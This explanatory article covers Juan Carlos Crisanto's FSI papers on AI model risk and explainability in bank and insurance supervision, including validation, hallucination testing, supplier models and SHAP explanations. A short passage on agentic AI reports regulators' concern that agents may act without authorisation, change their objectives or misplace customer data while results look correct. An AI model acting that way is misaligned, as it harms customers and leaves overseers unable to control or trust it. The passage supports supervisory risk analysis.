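# Juan Carlos Crisanto on model risk and explainability of AI in financial supervision

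## Crisanto, the Financial Stability Institute and how financial models are supervised

Juan Carlos Crisanto is Deputy Chair of the Financial Stability Institute (FSI), the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that supports financial supervisors with research and training. Central banks own the BIS, which is based in Basel, Switzerland. Supervisors are the public authorities that check whether banks and insurers are sound and treat their customers properly. In papers with several colleagues, Crisanto has argued that existing financial rules deal with most risks of artificial intelligence, but that firms will struggle to check and explain some AI models to the standard those rules set. He and his co-authors therefore want supervisors to clarify their expectations, especially where a model could do serious harm.

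Crisanto joined the BIS in August 2001 from Peru's authority for banks, insurers and pension funds, where he headed the regulation department. According to the BIS's page *Juan Carlos Crisanto*, he later worked on secondment at the secretariat of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the global standards for banks. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) writes those for insurance. According to its profile *Juan Carlos Crisanto*, he now runs the FSI day to day, oversees its work on technology and innovation, and leads its activities on insurance supervision.

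The FSI has no power over any bank or insurer. The Basel Committee and the IAIS agree on standards, national authorities turn them into rules, and the FSI helps those authorities put them into practice. In 2025 it published 14 policy papers, held 34 events and taught nearly 2,000 officials online, according to its *2025 in review*. Supervisors may well adopt ideas from FSI papers, but they are not obliged to. The papers carry a disclaimer that the views in them belong to the authors alone and not necessarily to the BIS or the Basel committees.

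### Who wrote what

Four FSI papers bear on the subject, and Crisanto is an author on two of them. Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong wrote the earliest, in 2021. They read the AI guidance that authorities had issued by then and found five recurring themes: reliability, accountability, transparency, fairness and ethics. In 2024, Crisanto, Prenio, Yong and Cris Benson Leuterio of the Philippine central bank updated that survey in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (FSI Insights no. 63) and asked how supervisors could enforce such guidance in practice. This paper is the main source for Crisanto's position.

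In September 2025 Fernando Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Fernando Restoy and Yong published *Managing explanations*, the FSI's Occasional Paper 24, which covers explainability at greater length. The paper cites Crisanto, but he is not an author. Two months later Crisanto published *Smart supervision*, FSI Insights 70, with Johannes Ehrentraud, Prenio and Yong. It is about training supervisors in technology and appears to be his latest publication that touches on AI.

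Prenio and Yong contributed to all four papers. The papers' common argument may owe as much to them as to Crisanto, and outsiders can't tell who wrote which sentences in a joint paper.

### Model risk and one credit-scoring model

US bank regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, so a spreadsheet that adds up columns is not a model. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. Firms control it through model risk management (MRM), which consists of governance, documentation, validation, monitoring and review.

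The best-known template for MRM comes from the United States. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. Crisanto and colleagues cite it in their 2024 paper, but the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and its counterparts. The main stages have survived. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, lists development, implementation, use and validation among the subjects of the 2011 text, and a bank that followed that text would recognise most of what the agencies now describe in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

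Suppose a bank wants to score applications for personal loans. It needs an estimate of the probability *p* that an applicant will default within a year. A traditional scorecard gets this from a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, such as income, existing debt or the number of missed payments. Each *b* is a weight that the bank estimates from its past loans. The bank lends if *p* is below a cut-off.

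The model needs an owner who is accountable for it, who here would be the head of consumer lending. The bank enters the scorecard in its inventory, the register of models in use or under development, and decides how much scrutiny it needs. The US agencies distinguish a model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, complexity and data, from its materiality, which reflects how much business depends on the output and what the bank uses it for. A scorecard with ten variables has a fairly low inherent risk, but if the bank uses it to decide on half its consumer loans, it is highly material, so the agencies recommend closer oversight.

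The developers start from a written statement of purpose, which guides their choice of data and method. They test the scorecard on loans they did not use to estimate it ("out-of-sample") and on loans from a different period ("out-of-time"), because a model that fits old loans well can still predict new ones badly. They document their work, including its assumptions and known limits, so that the bank can keep running the model after they leave.

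The users are the loan officers and credit managers. They are often the first to notice odd results, and the agencies want developers to listen to them. Users can also create model risk. If a manager starts using a personal loan model to score small businesses, the bank may lose money even if the model is sound, so the new use needs its own analysis.

Before a model is launched, people independent of its developers validate it, checking that it is sound and fit for its intended use. The agencies ask for "effective challenge", meaning critics with enough expertise to find the faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. These validators look first at conceptual soundness. With a scorecard they can read the weights one by one, and if higher income raises the estimated risk of default, other things equal, they will want to know why. They also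 compare predictions with outcomes. If the model gave a group of past borrowers a 3% chance of default and 6% of them defaulted, it underestimated their risk and the developers need to address that. A bank that needs a model urgently may use it before validation is complete, but it should then limit the use or watch the results more closely.

The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use. A recession, a new loan product or a different kind of customer can break the link between the *x*'s and default. The bank may then re-estimate the weights, rebuild the model, or add an overlay (a manual correction to the output). Internal auditors check whether the others did their jobs properly, without validating the scorecard again.

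### What the 2026 replacement changed

The new US text is looser than this sequence may suggest. The agencies expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 guidance had no such threshold. They also state that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of model risk. The OCC withdrew several older documents on the same day, including its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

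The scope of the guidance matters more for Crisanto's argument. The agencies left out generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content in response to a prompt, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks with some independence, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a neural network that scores loans, but for a chatbot built on a large language model, a bank has to rely on its general risk management. American Banker, a trade newspaper, ran an article complaining that this leaves bankers to answer many of the hard questions themselves.

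The OCC has since filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin it issued on 4 November. The title is the agency's new term for AI, following an executive order. In the accompanying framework, which applies chiefly to generative and agentic systems, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to supplement their existing work on model risk, governance and operations and not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Controls can grow stricter with the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the technology is, so a simple agent that can move money may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. But lawyers at Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), point out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves.

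### The argument of the 2024 paper

Crisanto and his co-authors start from the claim that the risks of AI in finance are mostly familiar. A bank or insurer that uses AI can make bad loans, underprice policies, suffer cyber attacks, treat customers unfairly or make the same mistake at the same time as all its competitors, but supervisors worried about all of these long before firms adopted AI. AI can make some risks worse, particularly model risk and data problems.

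*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024) is slightly inconsistent about generative AI. Its abstract says the technology may bring two fundamentally new risks, hallucination (false output presented as fact) and anthropomorphism (people treating the system as if it were human). The body of the paper, however, classes hallucination as a model risk and describes the risks of generative AI as mainly an extension of existing ones. The claim that AI's risks are familiar is therefore strongest for the kind of AI that scores loans.

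Crisanto and colleagues argue that existing rules mostly cover these risks. Governments have issued AI guidance for the whole economy, and its themes largely match what financial regulation already requires on governance, risk management and consumer protection. They suggest this overlap may be why few financial authorities have written separate rules for AI. They also mention an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, in which most respondents had no plans for new rules on AI in finance.

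The overlap of themes is good evidence that the rules have the right aims, but regulators' inaction is much weaker evidence that they are sufficient. An authority might also hold back because it lacks staff who understand the technology. A global study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, CCAF (2026), concluded that firms are deploying advanced AI faster than supervisors are building the frameworks and technical capacity to oversee it. One of the rulebooks the authors drew on, from the United States, now has a successor that has expressly excluded generative AI since April 2026.

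The third step is that a firm may be unable to comply with a rule even where it clearly applies, and the need for new guidance on models depends on this. The scorecard's validators could read its weights and check whether each made sense. A large neural network may have millions of weights, and no single one corresponds to income or missed payments. The firm must still validate the network, but the usual method no longer works. Crisanto and colleagues list lack of explainability among the model risks because it makes it harder to judge whether a model is conceptually sound.

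From this they conclude that authorities may need to give guidance in particular areas, especially for firms' core business and for uses that could hurt customers. The six areas they name are governance, expertise and skills, model risk management, data governance, new types of firm and business arrangement, and the oversight of outside technology providers. They recommend only that authorities review their existing rules and, "if needed", clarify them, revise them or write new ones.

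### How banks and insurers use AI

Most of the AI uses reviewed in the December 2024 paper were meant to make firms' internal work more efficient. Firms summarised documents, sorted email, wrote code and screened transactions for fraud and money laundering. HSBC estimated that its AI tool found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its old system, with 60% fewer alerts. The main exception was customer service, where the Chinese insurer Ping An reportedly used AI to handle about 870 million interactions in the first half of 2024. The examples come from desk research and talks with selected firms, often use the firms' own figures, and don't show how common each use was.

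Machine learning had been part of credit underwriting (deciding whether to lend, and at what price) for years. Some insurers were ahead of the banks, probably because they work with so much text, such as policy terms, claims and surveyors' reports. Most firms used generative AI only in experiments with employee productivity, and some banned it while they worked out safeguards. Their reasons for not using it with customers included the fear of giving wrong advice, dependence on outside suppliers and the need to validate the model's results. The firms' caution about validation gives some support to the third step of the argument.

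Adoption has sped up since then. The Financial Stability Board, a separate body that coordinates national financial authorities, reviewed the field in June 2026. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes banks as moving quickly to build AI into operations, fraud detection and credit risk, and insurers as replacing or supplementing their old rule-based systems in claims and underwriting. Banks now use decision trees and neural networks for credit scoring, some developed in-house and some by outside suppliers. It is harder to say how many firms are using AI. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* cites a large survey in which 65% were actively using AI and another 25% were assessing or piloting it, but the survey was done by Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

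By June 2026, US examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters story in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Banks are still more careful about using AI for core financial decisions in the front office than for middle- and back-office work. The Financial Stability Board says this is partly because the models are hard to explain.

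## Why AI makes model risk harder to manage

Crisanto and colleagues list several model risks besides lack of explainability: changing input data, overfitting and underfitting, out-of-date training data, hallucination, inconsistent answers, dependence on data quality, and people trusting a model to do more than it can. Bankers dealt with some of these risks long before they used AI, and their usual tests still detect them. Generative AI is harder to manage because some of those tests no longer work as intended.

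### Errors that older models also make

A model can become inaccurate because the data going into it have changed, which modellers call drift. Suppose the bank with the loan scorecard starts taking applications through a phone app. More of its applicants are now self-employed people whose incomes vary, so one month's income is a poorer guide to whether they will repay. Drift affects both scorecards and neural networks, but validators can check a scorecard's weights one by one against recent loans. The Financial Stability Board counts drift among the faults that are harder to detect when people can't explain the model.

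Some AI models also update themselves as new data arrive. Banks have procedures for approving changes to a model, but Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing explanations* that it is unclear what counts as a change for these models. If the weights change every night, the bank is no longer using the version its validators approved.

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data as well as lasting ones. If a few past defaulters happened to share a postcode and an employer, a very flexible model may treat that combination as risky and misjudge the next applicant who has both. An underfitted model is too simple and might, for example, give a certain amount of debt the same weight at every income, although the debt is a much heavier burden on a poor borrower. Neural networks are prone to overfitting because they can have more adjustable weights than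 there are data points. Developers can still detect overfitting with the standard test, which is to try the model on loans they held back from training and look for a sharp fall in accuracy.

Out-of-date training data are harder to deal with. Crisanto and colleagues give the example of an insurer that underprices its policies because its model's training data don't include a new disease. With invented numbers, suppose the model predicts average claims of $400 per policy and the insurer charges $440. If the disease adds $80 to average claims, the insurer loses $40 per policy before expenses, or $4 million on 100,000 policies. Tests on older data wouldn't reveal the problem, because those data contain no claims for the disease. The insurer may only find out when the claims arrive, after it has sold the policies at a fixed price. Retraining won't help until there are enough claims to train on,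 so the insurer's actuaries have to estimate the extra cost until then.

An insurer with a traditional pricing table would face the same problem. An opaque model adds the danger that underpricing can go undetected, a point Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from the IAIS.

People can also misuse a good model. Crisanto and colleagues worry that generative AI makes this more likely, because a system that talks can give users the impression that it thinks or has feelings. A loan officer who has read 200 accurate AI summaries may stop opening the files behind them. The bank's procedures would still list a human check that the officer no longer does. The Financial Stability Board warns against assuming that human involvement guarantees effective oversight. It also describes "shadow AI", tools that employees use without permission. These tools are not in the bank's model inventory, so nobody validates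 them.

### Why generative AI is hard to validate

A fixed scorecard gives the same score each time a validator enters the same applicant, but a large language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates probabilities for what comes next and usually picks one of the likely candidates by a random draw.

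Suppose a model is summarising a loan agreement and is about to state the type of interest rate. It assigns a probability of 97% to "fixed", which is correct, and 3% to "variable". A validator who runs the prompt once will probably see the right answer, but if staff run it 1,000 times, about 30 of the summaries will give the wrong type. The validator therefore has to repeat each test many times.

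Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute some hallucinations to unlikely draws of this kind. Hallucinations can also come from the training data. If the data are mostly wrong on some point, the most likely word may be wrong too, and removing the randomness would only make the error consistent. Validators need to test for both problems. Many firms try to reduce them with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up the firm's own documents and the model answers from those. Validators then also have to check that the system finds the right document and that the document is up to date.

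Another difficulty is that one model can serve many uses. The US agencies expect developers to start from a clear statement of purpose, which a scorecard has. But a bank may use the same language model to draft emails, summarise credit files and answer staff questions about policy. Good results on emails are poor evidence that the model will handle credit files well, so the bank has to validate each use separately, and employees can create a new use by typing a new request. Xiao (2026) reported in *Model risk in the age of generative AI* that banks are racing to understand these multi-purpose systems.

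There is often no agreed right answer to test an AI model's output against. A bank can compare a prediction of default with whether the borrower defaults within the year. A summary of a credit file is harder to check, because two competent credit officers will summarise the same file differently. A validator can mark an invented figure as a fault, but will find it harder to say whether leaving out a minor lawsuit is one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore on this lack of a "ground truth" in some of the newer uses of AI.

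Rare faults are easy to miss, even when everyone agrees on what a fault is. In 2024 Crisanto and colleagues cited an estimate that large language models hallucinated between 1.4% and 4.2% of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones behind that estimate, so a bank shouldn't expect the same rate today, but the figure can still illustrate how a small sample of outputs might miss a rare fault.

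Suppose a bank produces 10,000 summaries, and each has the same independent chance of containing a hallucination. At those rates, between 140 and 420 would be faulty. If a validator checks 100 at random, the chance of seeing no fault at all is:

- at 1.4%: (1 − 0.014)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 24%
- at 4.2%: (1 − 0.042)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

At the lower rate, about one validator in four would find nothing wrong with a system that had produced 140 faulty summaries. A validator would need to check about 213 summaries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. If a sample of 100 contains no faulty summaries, the true rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use, since a wrong figure in meeting notes matters less than one in a credit file.

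A more recent case shows that error rates can be much higher on a practical task. The Financial Stability Board describes a medium-sized bank that built an assistant to extract data from small firms' financial documents and draft credit proposals. The assistant cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes and extracted data with "over 80%" accuracy, so nearly one item in five could be wrong. This differs from a hallucination rate because the errors could include misread or missed figures as well as invented ones, but credit staff would still have to spend some of the time saved on checking and correcting the data.

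### Data quality and unknown training data

Bias can enter a model without anyone intending to discriminate. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its loan officers used to turn down most applicants from one district, the training data will contain few borrowers from there, and those few may be atypical. A model trained on these data may score the district badly. The bank will then lend there even less, leaving less data to correct the mistake in the next model. The Financial Stability Board describes such self-reinforcing bias as one result of poor data governance (how a firm collects, checks, protects and documents its data).

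To find such problems, a bank needs records of where its data came from (their provenance) and how it has changed them since. Crisanto and colleagues add that these records also help the bank to explain a decision to a customer and to judge whether new information from a rejected applicant is relevant.

Banks can rarely keep such records for a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that firms adapt to their own needs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think firms may never know what data went into these models. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Stanford University index that scored ten major developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. An EU code of practice has since given developers a standard form for passing on some of this information.

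Unknown training data also weaken out-of-sample tests. If a bank tests a language model on published company accounts, the model may already have been trained on them, so the bank can't tell whether a good result will carry over to documents outside the training data. The bank's own confidential files make a better test, provided it hasn't let the supplier train on them.

Crisanto and colleagues ask authorities to assess whether existing rules on model risk, privacy and information security adequately address these data problems. If not, authorities could strengthen them or write new rules on data governance as a whole. They also suggest that authorities survey what firms do and promote the better practices. They don't name a particular rule that falls short, so their suggestions are closer to a list of things to investigate than a proposal for reform.

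### Models from outside suppliers

Most banks cannot afford to build a large language model, so they buy access to one, but they remain accountable for how they use it. According to Crisanto and colleagues, firms are usually expected to validate a bought model to the same standard as their own. The contract should require the supplier to provide test results, evidence that the model suits the intended use, and a description of its limits.

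AI suppliers may keep their code and training methods secret to protect their business. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The Financial Stability Board warns that suppliers may also change the underlying model without adequate notice. A bank could then be relying on tests of an earlier version.

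Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared how authorities deal with this. Under the 2011 US guidance, a bank that bought a credit-scoring model whose supplier wouldn't reveal the code could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In sensitivity analysis, validators change one input at a time, such as the applicant's income, and see how the score changes. In benchmarking, they run the same applicants through another model, perhaps the bank's old scorecard, and investigate where the two disagree. Both methods work without the code, but they only reveal faults in the cases validators think to try. They are also harder to apply to a language model, because a different answer may come from the changed input or from randomness in how the model generates text.

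Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that a bank may have to base its validation on the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and says that a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand the model. Read literally, the Emirati rule would exclude every large language model, since even the developers don't fully understand how these work. But it gives suppliers a reason to disclose more, because they would otherwise lose the sale. The Japanese approach lets banks use good models that they can't inspect, though a supplier who discloses little may face an easier validation.

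The US approach has changed since that comparison. In their April 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that banks may not receive a supplier's code, data or methods. They still describe it as sound practice for banks to understand the model's design, development data and performance, then monitor it and compare its output with real outcomes. The guidance does not cover generative AI, but lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell stress that the omission does not exempt these tools from supervisors' expectations.

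Technology companies have proposed dividing responsibility between the supplier and the bank according to what each controls, as they already do for cloud computing. The supplier would document the foundation model, and the bank would be responsible for how it adapts and uses the model. Crisanto and colleagues think the bank's own monitoring might then be enough to establish that the model is reliable, but they doubt the arrangement would be fair to customers. If the foundation model largely determines a loan decision, the bank may be unable to explain the decision, and customers will probably blame the bank anyway. Making suppliers explain their part would require authorities to identify and oversee them, which many authorities have no power to do.

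The division of responsibility between bank and supplier is also less clear in practice than on paper. Suppose a supplier updates its model and the bank's tested instructions stop working properly. The supplier may have improved the model on average, and the bank may have changed nothing, so each could reasonably hold the other responsible.

### Are any of these risks new?

Crisanto and colleagues are inconsistent about whether AI presents new risks. In the abstract, they make an exception for generative AI, but in the body they treat only anthropomorphism as unique to it. They then conclude that AI does not currently appear to present any new risks.

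These statements are easier to reconcile if "risk" means a type of harm. A bank that lends based on an invented profit figure suffers an ordinary credit loss, but the error arises in a new way, and some of the work needed to find it is also new. Anthropomorphism likewise gives people a new reason to trust a model too much, though they could already make that mistake with spreadsheets.

Crisanto and his co-authors want authorities to clarify rules that firms find difficult to apply to AI. Their recommendations hardly depend on whether AI's risks are called new, since a familiar risk can create that difficulty as easily as a new one. But novelty has affected policy in the US, where the agencies gave it as their reason for leaving generative AI out of the 2026 guidance. If they had treated generative AI as an old risk in a new form, they might have included it and explained how to apply the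 existing principles. Their definition of a model would still have been awkward to apply, since it covers methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, and a written summary is not a quantitative estimate.

AI agents fit that definition even less well because they take actions. The Financial Stability Board said in 2026 that not all of AI's risks are new, but agentic AI brings some newer ones. An agent may do things that nobody authorised, change its objectives as circumstances change, or disrupt the databases and other systems it connects to. Several agents can also interact in ways that nobody foresaw, so testing each one alone isn't enough.

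An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, an agent will complete 200 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). It may correct some of its errors, but it may also do harm that doesn't show in the result. For example, an agent could reconcile a set of accounts perfectly after copying customer data to the wrong place, and a validator who looked only at the accounts would pass it. Once a bank has many agents, people can't watch every step in real time. The Financial Stability Board suggests that monitoring may need another AI system, which the bank would also have to validate.

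Supervisors already know the harms agents can cause, such as unauthorised payments and leaked data, from cases involving human staff. In that sense, the claim that the risks are familiar still holds. But agents weaken the idea that firms can control those risks mainly by validating a model before they use it, because the danger depends so much on what the agent can access and do afterwards. The OCC seems to have drawn a similar conclusion in its 2026 framework, which gives examiners "extensions" to model risk management alongside sections on permitted uses, human control and cybersecurity.

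Banks can sometimes design an agent so that validation remains manageable. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud team reviews every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year from a year earlier, though other changes may have contributed. The agent's reasoning may be hard to follow and vary from one run to the next, but each proposed rule is fixed, and the team can test it on past transactions before approving it.

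## What an explainable model is and how far AI can be explained

Definitions of explainability differ, so a bank that has to explain its loan model must first find out what its supervisor means by the term. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected several. US agencies have described explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD focuses on customers, who should get easily understood information about how a system reached its result.

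### Opposite definitions in two FSI papers

Crisanto and colleagues follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. Nine months later, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues defined explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a person why a model produced an output, and interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand the model's inner workings. They mention in a footnote that NIST uses the terms the other way round.

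The choice of definition could decide which models a bank may use. If a supervisor required models that refuse loans to be "interpretable", a bank would have to give up its neural network under the 2025 definition, because nobody can follow the network's workings. Under NIST's definition, it could keep the network if staff could say why it refused an applicant and what that meant. If the supervisor required "explainable" models instead, NIST's definition would be the harder one to meet. A bank that operates in several countries could meet one definition where the supervisor meant the other.

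Crisanto and his co-authors recommended that authorities define basic concepts as a first step. Prenio and Yong helped to write both papers, so the reversal of definitions between them is quite good evidence that this step is needed. The 2025 definitions are more convenient for describing AI because they allow for a model that people can partly explain without being able to follow how it works. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues stress that explainability is a matter of degree, and how much explanation is enough depends on the use and on who is asking.

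A model is auditable if its owner has properly documented its design, processes and data. This doesn't make it explainable, since a bank can keep perfect records of a neural network and still not know why it turned down an applicant. Disclosure means telling customers that they are dealing with AI, what it decides about them and what follows from the decision. More recent guidance also calls for telling them the reasons for the decision.

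### What existing guidance requires

In 2021 NIST published four voluntary principles for explainable AI:

- The system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs.
- Its intended users can understand the explanations.
- The explanations accurately reflect how the system reached the output.
- The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

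Crisanto and colleagues looked for these principles in AI guidance and MRM rules. They found the principle of giving reasons in AI guidance, but often had to infer it from MRM rules, for example from provisions on validation reports. Both broadly supported understandable explanations suited to the audience and generally expected explanations to be accurate. AI guidance also generally expected firms to communicate a system's limits.

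The match is looser for the last two principles. As evidence on accuracy, the paper mostly cites rules about disclosing material information, such as the factors behind a decision. But a bank could disclose a sensible list of factors that its model didn't use. Likewise, a firm can warn people about a system's limits and then run the system outside them. Qatar's central bank goes further on limits by requiring a human overseer who can stop a high-risk system.

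Pérez-Cruz and colleagues read six MRM documents from authorities in five countries and found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. The others required it implicitly. Directors can't challenge a model they don't understand, developers can't document the logic of a model they can't follow, and validators can't easily judge whether it is conceptually sound. Complex models are the hardest to explain, but they also tend to get a higher risk rating, so they face stricter checks and the greatest demands for explanation.

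Canada has since made the requirement explicit. *Guideline E-23*, issued by OSFI, the country's supervisor of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Firms must set explainability requirements when they develop a model, and these may vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers. Independent reviewers then check that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". OSFI wrote in its letter on the guideline that it had added guidance on explainability because stakeholders requested it.

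The United States has moved towards fewer instructions. In April 2026 the OCC withdrew the handbook booklet in which it had told banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. In guidance issued that day, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies name "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess conceptual soundness, with benchmarking against other models as an alternative.

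### Who needs an explanation

A validator wants to know how the model behaves across all applicants, which specialists call global explainability. If the estimated risk of default falls once debt passes a certain level, the validator needs to find out whether this reflects real borrowers or a quirk of the data. Board members need less detail, but they should know what the model relies on, where it is likely to fail and what the bank will do if it does.

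Supervisors need enough information to test whether the bank understands its own model. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, has looked more closely at AI applications whose decisions a firm had to justify to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It wanted to know what drove the results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

A refused applicant wants one decision explained, which calls for local explainability. A full technical account would be useless to most applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once, so even an accurate explanation of a large model has to leave most of it out. The applicant mainly needs to know whether the bank made a mistake and what would change the decision.

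### The duty to give reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders, insurers and others to notify consumers when they make an adverse decision based on a consumer report, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) noted in the Federal Register (2024).

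Crisanto and colleagues cite a 2022 CFPB circular on how lenders should explain credit refusals when they use complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew that circular and a later one about sample forms on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars only interpreted the law. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, and none of the three main changes that Financial Services Perspectives (2026) lists concerns refusal notices. US lenders therefore still have to give reasons for refusals, but they have less official guidance on how to do so when they use AI models.

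The position in the European Union is less clear. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring of individuals and for pricing life and health insurance. The right was due to start on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

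The amended *Article 113* delays three sections of the Act. Article 86 is in none of them, so on a literal reading its right to an explanation already exists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and an applicant could argue that some already do.

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumers' organisation BEUC defends the right to an explanation by arguing that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why it was made. The law doesn't specify a method for explaining decisions. Pavlidis (2024) pointed out in *Unlocking the Black Box* that the exact techniques had yet to be determined and tested in practice.

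### How the techniques work

Some models need no special technique. In a decision tree, a validator can follow the branches from an applicant's data to the result. A generalised additive model replaces each weight in the scorecard with a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The bank can plot each curve and see, for example, that risk falls steeply as income rises to $40,000 and barely changes after that.

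For a neural network, the bank has to use a post hoc technique, which explains outputs after training without simplifying the model. One option is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. The bank might run 50,000 past applications through its network and train a small decision tree to predict the network's decisions rather than who defaulted. If the tree matches the network in 92% of cases, it gives a fair picture of what the network usually does. But it mispredicts the network's decisions for the other 4,000 applicants, who may be the unusual ones that validators most want to understand.

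LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a surrogate around one applicant. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the application, with a little more income or a little less debt, and gets the network's score for each. It then fits a simple model to those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Over a small enough range, even a complicated curve looks almost straight, so the simple model can be quite accurate. The bank has to decide what counts as close, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

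A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Applicants can understand this and perhaps act on it. But several different changes may each have been enough to reverse the decision, and the bank chooses which one to mention. The advice can also go out of date if the bank changes its model before the applicant reapplies.

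SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a prediction among the inputs. It uses a formula from game theory, originally a way to share the winnings of a team among its members. If N is the set of all n inputs and v(S) is the model's prediction when it knows only the inputs in the set S, the credit for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when input i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change so that the sum equals the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

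Take an applicant with a low income and a lot of debt. To hide an input from the model, suppose the bank substitutes a typical applicant's figure (SHAP software usually averages over many applicants). The predicted risk of default is 10% with both inputs hidden, 16% with only income known, 14% with only debt known, and 26% with both known. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Points credited to income | Points credited to debt |
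|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 16 − 10 = 6 | 26 − 16 = 10 |
| Debt, then income | 26 − 14 = 12 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 9 | 7 |

The credits add up to 16 points, the gap between 10% and 26%. But low income adds 6 points by itself and high debt adds 4. The other 6 arise because this applicant has both, and SHAP splits them equally between the two inputs. An applicant who sees "income 9, debt 7" can't tell that 6 of the 16 points come from the combination.

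If the bank's cut-off is 20%, the applicant could get the loan by reducing the debt to a typical level, which would cut the risk to 16%. A typical income with the same debt would also be enough, because the risk would then be 14%. A counterfactual would show the applicant that either change is enough, which the SHAP credits don't show. An additive model could show the interaction directly if its developers included a separate term for income and debt together.

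The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs have four possible sets, but 30 have more than a billion, so for many models the software has to estimate the credits from a sample.

### How reliable the explanations are

Crisanto and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority survey on the measures financial institutions use to explain their models. Shapley values were the most common, at 40% of respondents, followed by better reporting and documentation of the method (28%), graphical tools (20%) and sensitivity analysis (8%). The authority was consulting on models for regulatory capital, so the shares may differ in consumer lending. Documentation helps auditors more than it helps an applicant who has been refused credit.

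A popular explainability technique may still give a wrong account of a model. Crisanto and colleagues also report that FinRegLab, a US research organisation, tested such techniques on machine learning models for credit underwriting, including some complex ones. Not all of the techniques reliably captured key aspects of how the models behaved, and people needed to understand the underlying credit data to make sense of the results. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that no single technique suits every model, and they want authorities to say which qualities firms should look for when choosing one.

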